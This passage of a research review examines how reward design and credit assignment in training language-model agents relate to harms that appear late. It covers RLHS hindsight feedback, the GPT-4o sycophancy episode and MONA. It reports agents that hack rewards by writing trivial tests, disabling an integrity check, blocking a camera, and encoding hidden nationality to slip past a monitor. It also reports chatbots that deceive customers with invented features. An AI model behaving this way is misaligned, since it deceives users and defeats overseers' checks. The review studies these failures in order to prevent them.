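Zhu and colleagues report that GraphHCA outperforms GRPO by up to 24.6 points on ALFWorld and outperforms the best step-level method they compared it with by up to 4.7 points. Finer credit clearly helps on ALFWorld, but GiGPO, which uses no hindsight, already achieves most of the improvement.

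The WebShop results are less certain. Tan and colleagues report that HCAPO raised the larger model's success rate from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8%, but the table lists a GRPO score of 75.0%, taken from another paper. The two GRPO scores differ by 8.9 percentage points, more than HCAPO's reported gain of 7.7 points. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so small differences in the table may come from differences in training set-up.

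On WebShop with the smaller model, RELACE reached 75.8% when it weighted actions by the hindsight score alone and 79.4% when it divided that score by the original one. This fits the theory, since an action may look likely in hindsight only because the agent would have taken it anyway. But Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their scores as measuring relevance, not causal contribution. The ratio shows how the outcome changes the score a language model gives an action, and that change depends on what the model has already learned about causes.

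### Does any of this measure harm?

Research on credit assignment for language models is mostly about completing tasks. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published up to July 2026, 56 of which propose a core method. In both settings he covers, he defines the reward by the final result, meaning whether the answer is correct or whether the task succeeded. He also lists six reasons credit can be hard to identify, such as hidden information and the difficulty of replaying a run, but he doesn't list whether the reward includes the harm an agent causes.

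This focus on success is built into the algorithms. RELACE multiplies its hindsight weight by the final reward, so if a failed run earns zero, every action in it gets a weighted return of zero, whatever its weight. The failed run still scores lower than successful ones, but the hindsight weights don't identify which of its actions caused the failure. HCAPO also multiplies by the final reward, and it conditions hindsight only on success.

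Both algorithms also remove negative step-level corrections from successful runs. Tan and colleagues call this a "do-no-harm" mask, because it protects useful actions from noisy estimates. However, if "migration complete" counts as success, the mask would also protect a step that damaged the data.

An engineer could adapt these methods by giving corruption a negative reward and reporting it in the prompt. The quick method would then receive more of the penalty if the model rated it a likely explanation for the corruption. This would probably work better for harms described in the model's training data than for new ones.

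Meng and colleagues come closest to measuring harm. They limit how often their agent makes unsupported claims and how often it tries to read fields reserved for the evaluator. But the replays measure only each action's effect on the final score. For these two behaviors, training simply adds up the instances that come after each action, so the system assigns credit less carefully for harm than for success.

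### Exact credit for the wrong reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small test environments in which the agent trains on an observed reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these environments to text and trained Qwen2.5 models in four of them with GRPO.

In one environment, called Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it. After training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The next largest reached about 25 and 10, respectively, in two of three runs. Before training, the models scored badly on both measures and showed no such gap.

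Çağatan and Zhao then replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which assigns credit to each step. In the two environments where they compared the algorithms, the agents settled on the same behaviour as before. They conclude that credit assignment was not the main problem, because the models never tried the safe route and so finer credit had nothing to reinforce.

That explanation fits the other environment, Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden scores are the same. The smaller models mistook water for the goal and ended the episode by walking into it, so they had few successes to learn from. In Absent Supervisor, lack of exploration is probably only part of the reason. When Çağatan and Zhao prompted the model to explore, it explored at first, then found and settled on the shortcut, which earns more observed reward when no supervisor is present.

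In a third environment, Boat Race, the observed reward barely distinguished good behavior from bad. Trained models learned to step back and forth over one tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that Çağatan and Zhao had not trained on the task completed proper laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. They suggest that GRPO's coarse credit made this failure worse, but they did not test GiGPO there. Finer credit might have helped, but the observed rewards for the two behaviors differed by only about 2 points.

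The figures for a box-pushing environment in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) make the problem exact. The agent can push a box straight into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a detour that leaves the box movable:

| Route | Observed reward | Advantage from observed reward | Hidden score | Advantage from hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the corner | 45 | +1 | 35 | −4 |
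| Detour | 43 | −1 | 43 | +4 |

For an agent that takes each route half the time, perfect credit assignment on the observed reward gives an advantage of +1 for the harmful route and −1 for the safe one, as in the database example when the penalty never arrives. A noisier algorithm might take a long time to detect this 2-point difference, so the agent could learn the harmful route sooner with better credit assignment.

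Even if nobody penalises corruption, a network can learn that a corrupted database makes it 1.71 times as likely that the agent used the quick method. But the hindsight formula multiplies this correct ratio by a reward of zero, so it has no effect on the update. For the ratio to matter, a person or a reward model has to identify the corruption as harmful and give it a negative score.

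## How much of the future does a reward model see?

In the database example, an engineer decided in advance to subtract 100 points for corruption. Nobody can list such penalties for most of what a language model does, such as giving advice. Developers therefore often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score the agent's behaviour in place of a human judge. People usually choose right after reading the answers, so the scores can reflect only the consequences they foresaw.

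### From comparisons to scores

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set out the usual procedure. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Engineers fit the reward model so that it makes the judges' choices as probable as possible. They then train the agent to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the agent on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it depends on the judges' foresight in the same way.

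A reward model's scores can reflect a harm that is years away if the judges expect it. Suppose judges compare a quick and a careful database migration on the day both finish, and 70% prefer the quick one because it took less time. The fitted score for the quick method is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher. Corruption that appears months later changes none of those choices, so it changes neither score. But if the judges were database specialists who knew the risk, 90% of them might pick the careful method, and its score would be 2.2 higher.

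This limit is separate from the agent's own horizon, which depends on the discount factor γ and the length of the episode. Extending that horizon does not add any consequences to the reward model's scores. An agent with γ = 1 and a year-long episode would count every score in full, but it would still learn the quick method if the reward model gave that method higher scores and nobody scored the corruption. Conversely, an agent whose episode ends after one answer can learn to avoid a harm ten years away if the judges marked the answer down for it.

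### Foresight value and hindsight value

An agent can also change what the judge expects. Liang and colleagues consider a person who consults an AI until time k and then acts for another N steps. The person's utility is the discounted sum of the rewards in that second period:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), for t from k to k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is what the person does. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so any rating at that point is an estimate. Liang and colleagues define two estimates, which differ in whose beliefs about the world they use:

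- The foresight value is the average of U if the state of the world at time k follows the person's own beliefs after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the average of U if that state follows the beliefs of a world model, a program that predicts what will happen.

A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three sets in the shop has it. Liang and colleagues use a utility measure that scores buying nothing as 0 and buying something unsuitable as −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

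| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of them has 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "The cheapest one has 8K" | Buys the cheapest | 1 | −1 |

The false answer gets the higher foresight value because it changes the beliefs used in the estimate. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys when answers are scored by hindsight value, but the false answer then scores lower because the simulated television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot claimed. Engineers can keep the world model's predictions about the television independent of those claims by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

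Both values assume that someone can judge the outcome once it is known. Perfect foresight wouldn't solve the separate problem of a judge who cannot see what the agent did.

### Showing the outcome before asking for a rating

Liang and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A simulated customer talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. The world model then simulates how the purchase turns out. The judge compares the service with that of a second shop only after receiving both the conversation and the outcome. These comparisons replace the immediate ones, and the rest of the training stays the same.

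The RLHS paper tested its method in three advice settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and the choice of an online course. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features whose descriptions could be good, bad or missing. The chatbot had the full table of features, but the customer had to ask the chatbot about them.

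The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models from Meta with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the judge and the world model. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the chatbots on another 1,200 cases. In most experiments the judge learned only about the item the customer chose, a setup they call partial hindsight.

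For Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, trained with PPO, the results were:

| Feedback in training | World model | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight | Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. They were nearly as satisfied as the scale allows, even though they would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to invent or exaggerate good features and play down bad ones. With DPO, immediate feedback gave a utility of −0.51 and hindsight again gave 0.18. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

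The effect went beyond shopping. Before training on the shopping task, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 on the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness. After training, it averaged 0.43 with immediate feedback and 0.50 with hindsight.

### Would real customers notice?

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one shopping scenario with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the RLHS version. Participants asked about the feature they needed or about prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item, and Liang and colleagues used that choice to measure regret.

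| Measure | Immediate feedback | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, and slightly higher for the worse one, which was trained on immediate feedback. A company that compared them on immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the RLHS version. First ratings correlated significantly with utility for the RLHS version but not for the other, so more honest advice also made customers' first impressions more informative.

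Liang and colleagues separately compared the simulated judge with real people on ten scenarios, with 30 people for each. Its choice of the better shop matched the majority's in all ten. This is encouraging, but ten shopping choices are a small sample, and a judge that matches people's choices about televisions may not match their choices about medical or financial decisions.

### How accurate does the simulator have to be?

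Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can work even with an inaccurate world model, because the errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. They tested this by using the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model as the simulator (third row of the first results table). Utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator, a difference not much bigger than the reported uncertainty, and both results are far better than −0.71.

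The argument is right about the incentive, but the world model's errors can still distort training. Suppose the cheapest television doesn't have 8K, but the world model assigns probability p that it does. The false answer then has a hindsight value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the truthful one still has 0. The chatbot can't raise p by exaggerating, but if p happens to be above one half, training still rewards the false answer.

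*RLHS* tested an easy case for a simulator, because the outcome was whether one product had one feature, which the shop's own table usually showed. In the database example, a crude simulator might be good enough, as a poor critic might, because either only has to put the extra risk of corruption above 2 percentage points. But a simulator that doesn't model delayed corruption would show the judge two successful migrations.

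A simulator can also be accurate about most details and wrong about the result that matters. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which studies how AI agents can choose between candidate programs without running them, gives a deliberately simple example. One program succeeds 80% of the time and the other 30%. Each program's log has one entry for the result and ten for other details. Those details are positive 10% of the time for the better program and 90% for the worse one. A simulator limited to a single number per program for all eleven entries predicts about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse. It therefore picks the worse program every time, whereas the same kind of model fitted only to the result picks the better one.

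The example proves only that such a failure is possible, because real simulators can use far more than one number. But a record of a database migration also has thousands of routine entries for each sign of corruption, so a simulator may imitate such records well and still predict harm poorly.

### What hindsight can leave out

A judge with partial hindsight doesn't know about the options the customer didn't choose. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The RLHS chatbot said only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher had the required racks, so the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain, although the purchase's utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight might still encourage a chatbot to conceal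 prices. A judge with information about all three options could have caught the mistake.

Comparisons also don't record how large a harm is. Suppose judges compare a quick database migration with a careful one after learning how both turned out. If only one migration corrupted its database, they choose the other. If the outcomes match, they choose the quick one 70% of the time. If quick migrations corrupt the database 30% of the time and careful ones 5% of the time, only the careful migration causes corruption in 3.5% of pairs, only the quick one does in 28.5%, and the outcomes match in the remaining 68%. The judges therefore choose the quick migration in 3.5% + 0.7 × 68%, or about 51%, of pairs.

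A reward model that scores migrations before their outcomes are known would learn from these choices to score the quick method slightly higher. This would happen even though every judge had perfect hindsight, because a judge can only reject the corrupted migration, whether the corruption lost 3 points or 100. Judges could avoid this by comparing the two methods over many migrations, or by rating outcomes on a scale that reflects the size of the loss.

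The simulation also has to run long enough to include the harm. Liang and colleagues prove that cutting it off after N steps changes the measured difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

This limit shrinks as N grows, but only because the definition of utility discounts late harms. It offers little reassurance to someone who cares as much about a harm at step 2,000 as about one at step 10.

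In the experiments, the consequence followed a single decision. Liang and colleagues note that a simple query to a simulator may not capture processes with many stages, where each outcome changes what people do next. The chatbots were also very small by 2026 standards. The judge in RLHS still reads the conversation, so a more capable chatbot might influence the rating in ways these models didn't.

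### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Immediate approval can badly mislead the developer of a commercial chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

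OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that Tuesday, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer account, from 2 May, says the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

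OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the new signal. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Immediate ratings in the 200-person study similarly failed to show which chatbot served people worse.

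The episode is weaker evidence about late harm because people recognised the flattery within days. Any damage to users who acted on the model's encouragement would have taken longer to appear, and OpenAI's account doesn't include any measurement of it.

Evidence from another company's chatbot suggests that the problem is wider than one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort users' beliefs, or lead them to value judgments that were not their own or actions they might regret. Even the most common severe kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average.

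Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential for harm. So broader instructions to the judges may help, but they don't guarantee that the judges will foresee what a user does next.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in its feedback. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It doesn't explain how, or say whether those measures affect training. It also says OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

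Tracking return visits covers a longer period but doesn't necessarily measure benefit, since someone who has become dependent on a chatbot also returns every day. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how recommender systems ran into the same problem earlier. Platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term value, but they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the service. According to the paper, such measures often fail to address harms such as addiction and can make them worse.

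### Asking again days or weeks later

Using real outcomes would avoid the simulator's errors. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after showing that the answers measure something meaningful.

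Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, and a judge of that single answer would probably approve. Over several weeks, the same reassurance can keep the user from facing the situation. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Scores for features of a single answer that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty.
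- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
- Direct comparisons of whole conversations, in which judges prefer those that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension called BITE, which asks users to rate a conversation on a topic such as shopping, travel or homework after it ends. If a later email on the same topic shares enough words with the conversation, BITE treats this as a sign that the user may have acted on the advice and asks for a second rating. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

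When people changed their minds, they mostly became more critical. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Clarity ratings changed in 29 cases and fell in all of them. Harmfulness ratings changed in 15 cases, and in all of them participants judged the answer more harmful the second time. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

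These results show that delayed ratings can contain new information, but not how much. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five measures tested, one such result could easily occur by chance. Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded conversations, and a matching email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also warn that being asked to reflect may itself have made people more critical.

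Collecting enough ratings looks feasible for a large company. At the rate in this study, about 1,240 people could supply 11,000 pairs of ratings in two weeks, which is the number of comparisons Liang and colleagues used for each setting. A reward model fitted to late ratings could then score new answers immediately, so engineers would not have to wait for each outcome or go back to an old version of the agent.

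Interpreting the late ratings is harder. In ordinary training the judge compares two answers to the same question, but a real user acts on only one of them, so the other has no outcome. Developers would have to compare different users or simulate the missing outcome. Denton and colleagues add that long-term effects are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour, because so much else happens in people's lives. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem.

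Anderson and colleagues accept that answers to follow-ups could be sparse, biased and intrusive to collect, and that a company which trains for well-being has to decide what counts as well-being. They reply that users should opt in and be able to overrule the assistant, and that companies already optimise for measures such as engagement, which also shape people's lives without anyone checking the effects. Other researchers object to training on late outcomes at all, because an agent might learn to control those outcomes.

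None of this work has yet trained a language model on judgements that users gave days or weeks later. BITE only collects ratings, and Anderson and colleagues only propose an approach. Denton and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that developers do not yet systematically turn evidence about long-term effects into training objectives. The nearest published case is a Netflix recommender. According to *GenRec* (2026), it is trained on short-term proxies for long-term satisfaction because measuring long-term satisfaction directly is slow and gives noisy results.

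Waiting helps only if the user eventually recognises the harm. Sharma and colleagues found around 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it almost at once. A follow-up question would probably have caught those cases. In around 50 others, people had adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and had acted on them, sometimes losing money or damaging relationships. Most of them still held the beliefs, so a reward model trained on their later ratings might learn to encourage the same delusions in other users.

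## Should agents be trained on late outcomes at all?

Training on late outcomes gives an agent a reason to avoid harm that appears late, but also a reason to interfere with whatever reveals the harm. Suppose an integrity check runs long after each database migration, and the agent loses 100 points only if the check finds corruption. The agent can switch the check off, but loses 1 point if it does.

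| Plan | Average return if late penalties don't count | Average return if they do | Actual value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, check on | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful, check off | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Quick, check on | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Quick, check off | 9 | 9 | −21 |

If late penalties don't count, the agent learns the quick method and leaves the check on, since switching it off loses a point and gains nothing. If they do count, the agent's best plan is to use the quick method and switch the check off. Counting late penalties therefore makes the agent slightly worse for the company, which also stops finding out about the corruption. But if the agent couldn't reach the check, counting them would lead it to the careful method.

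Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this kind of strategy multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. The agent follows an undesired plan that earns a high return, and at least two of its steps are needed for that return, though none is enough alone. Here, the return of 9 requires both the quick method and the disabled check. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells a user what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step hacking is harder to detect because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones and lead to situations no overseer has seen before.

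A flawed measure can miss a lot on long tasks, as coding agents show. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests of individual features while they worked. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a working compiler.

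Some of the gap that Zhao and colleagues attribute entirely to reward hacking is probably ordinary failure, since weaker models had larger gaps. Program size also explained only about a fifth of the variation. The benchmark varies the length of the task, not how far ahead rewards counted in training. It therefore supports the claim that visible scores become less reliable on longer tasks, but a separate experiment is needed to test the effect of a longer training horizon.

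### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose to leave later rewards out of training and have an overseer judge how useful each action will be. They call the method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In state s, training favours the action a with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. As with a discount factor of γ = 0, no later reward affects the choice.

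In their blog post about the *MONA* paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways an agent can learn to take the future into account. In "foresight-via-optimization", later rewards flow back to earlier actions, so training can discover plans that nobody anticipated. In "foresight-via-reward", the overseer who sets the reward scores an action more highly because they expect it to be useful later. MONA keeps only the second. An agent can still learn to carry out a long plan if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

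To make this judgement, the overseer can listen to the agent's explanation, commission a research project or set up a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. But it must not use what actually happened after the action. In the discussion below the post, Farquhar and colleagues say they would probably make one exception for an agent that operates a computer. To prevent obvious mistakes, they would let the overseer see the state immediately after the action, such as the page that opened after a click.

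If the overseer of the database agent knows the true corruption rates, it can score the agent's choice of method immediately, however late the corruption appears. It gives the quick method −20 and the careful one 3. It gives switching off the check −1, because it has no reason to approve of that. The agent therefore learns to migrate carefully and leave the check on.

### Which later events does the agent have an incentive to control?

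Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Under an earlier theorem, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that the agent's objective counts.

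In ordinary reinforcement learning, action aᵢ affects the immediate state sᵢ, which affects the next state sᵢ₊₁, and so on to the end of the episode at step T. Every state affects a reward, and the objective counts them all. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i onwards. In MONA, the only paths that end in a counted reward are

aᵢ → sᵢ → immediate reward
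aᵢ → sᵢ → approval

This directly implies the theorem that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate state, reward and approval, but not the later states sᵢ₊₁ to s_T or rewards rᵢ₊₁ to r_T. So during the migration, the database agent has no incentive to affect whether the integrity check runs later.

An agent trained only on an overseer's approval has no direct incentive to affect whether the data is sound later, so any protection against late harm has to come from that approval. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval, and it may learn to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good.

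The theorem describes the training objective, so it doesn't guarantee how a trained network will behave. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a first step that looks good on its own could happen to set up a reward hack that the agent then exploits. An agent with its own goals might also choose an approved action because that action commits later steps to those goals.

The way engineers select agents can also restore the incentive to pursue later reward. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training can favour agents that give up reward now for better conditions later, even when the discount factor γ is 0. A company that trained many agents with MONA but kept the one with the highest total reward could bring back the same incentive.

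### Three tests of multi-step hacking

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments built to make multi-step hacking possible and easy to detect. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both forms of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the test-writing environment, the agent read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the solution, and its score depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. Because the agent was already good at such problems, it was prompted to be a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

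After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it repeated one test ten times with a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. Its observed reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests that covered the whole problem. The MONA agent had a lower observed reward but did much better on the separate tests. This pattern held across ten runs of each method. Both agents tried writing trivial tests during training, but MONA did not reinforce this behavior.

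In the loan environment, the agent first had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised the first step if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision and cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The agent received 1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 for making the other one, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

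The ordinary agent scored well above this, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to pass on the applicant's nationality indirectly in the summary and use it in the decision. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance.

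This experiment is good evidence that a later reward can teach an agent to hide information in an earlier step, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent earned more by mentioning nationality, and it still concealed the information. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

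The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode is supposed to end after one box, but it ends only if the camera detects the box going in. An agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, which earns nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1.

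Here Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon. With a very short horizon and inaccurate approval, the agent often failed to do anything useful. With a somewhat longer horizon it pushed in a single box, and with an even longer one it learned to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. This shows the dilemma clearly, because lengthening the horizon makes the agent competent but eventually lets it find the hack.

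*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the version that trains a neural network. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath calculated these rates from the original researchers' released results, so they confirm the published contrast but do not come from a new run of the full experiment.

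The overseer in this test was also unusually good, because Farquhar and colleagues calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped it from doing so. So MONA can correct a multi-step hack as well as prevent one, at least when the overseer knows exactly what the agent should do.

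A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on competitive bidding, as did agents trained with MONA. Longer horizons make multi-step hacking possible, but agents don't always learn it.

### What happens when approval depends on outcomes?

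One way to improve the overseer's judgement is to run the rest of the task and see how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision. The researchers used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

Reward hacking came back. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later decisions, but it learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without being told what it was. Changing the nationality on an application again changed the decision. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the approval now depends on what happens after the action, which adds another path from the agent's decision to its reward.

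Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result.
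5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second to be right in many cases and used it in the main language model experiments. The third can go wrong even if no one runs the task. Traders who noticed a hidden nationality signal might correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked. The ranking is a reasoned conjecture, and the loan experiment tests only one point on it.

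Heath began to test overseers that have to learn what to approve. He trained one simple classifier to predict the intended behaviour in Camera Dropbox and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their probabilities as the approval. The best agent trained with this approval never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% with exact approval.

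This was a very small pilot. Heath trained his agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. The best agent was trained for 1,536 steps. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could produce a competent and safe agent, or one that learns to exploit the classifiers, so the zero is very little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

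### Harms that the overseer does not foresee

MONA can penalise a harm only if the overseer expects it. Suppose the overseer believes that the quick method corrupts 1% of databases and the careful one none. The quick method scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the careful one 8, so the agent learns to use the quick method, which actually corrupts 30%. The corruption appears six months later but doesn't affect training, because MONA excludes such outcomes by design. An ordinary agent with a long enough horizon would learn from the penalty, if it couldn't interfere with the check.

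Overseers can also easily miss small harms that add up. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 shortcuts, and each earns the company 0.01 points but does 0.03 points of damage, which is too little for the overseer to notice. The overseer approves each one, and the company loses a net 20 points. A chatbot that keeps reassuring the same user can do gradual harm in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but too small to do unacceptable damage on its own. Larger steps give the agent more room to hack the reward within a step. With very small steps, the overseer has to predict more of what the agent will do next, and gradual harm is probably harder to see.

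The company could tell the overseer about the corruption, and the overseer could then give quick migrations lower scores from then on. This lets late outcomes influence training again, but only after a person has understood why the method is dangerous. An agent would find this harder to exploit than an automatic penalty, but it would be slower and would work badly for harms whose cause nobody can explain.

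### The dispute over hindsight feedback

Liang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from their RLHS experiments, in which showing the judge simulated outcomes kept a chatbot from learning to mislead customers. The ratings matched customers' real interests best when the judge learned about every product on offer, including those the customer hadn't bought. More information about outcomes improved the feedback in these experiments, whereas in the MONA ranking, more dependence on outcomes counts as less safe.

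Farquhar and colleagues answer that RLHS addresses a single-step problem, in which the model tells people what they want to hear, but that using hindsight allows multi-step hacking. Their example is the loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they would use foresight feedback and address single-step hacking separately, by giving human judges better tools and assistance.

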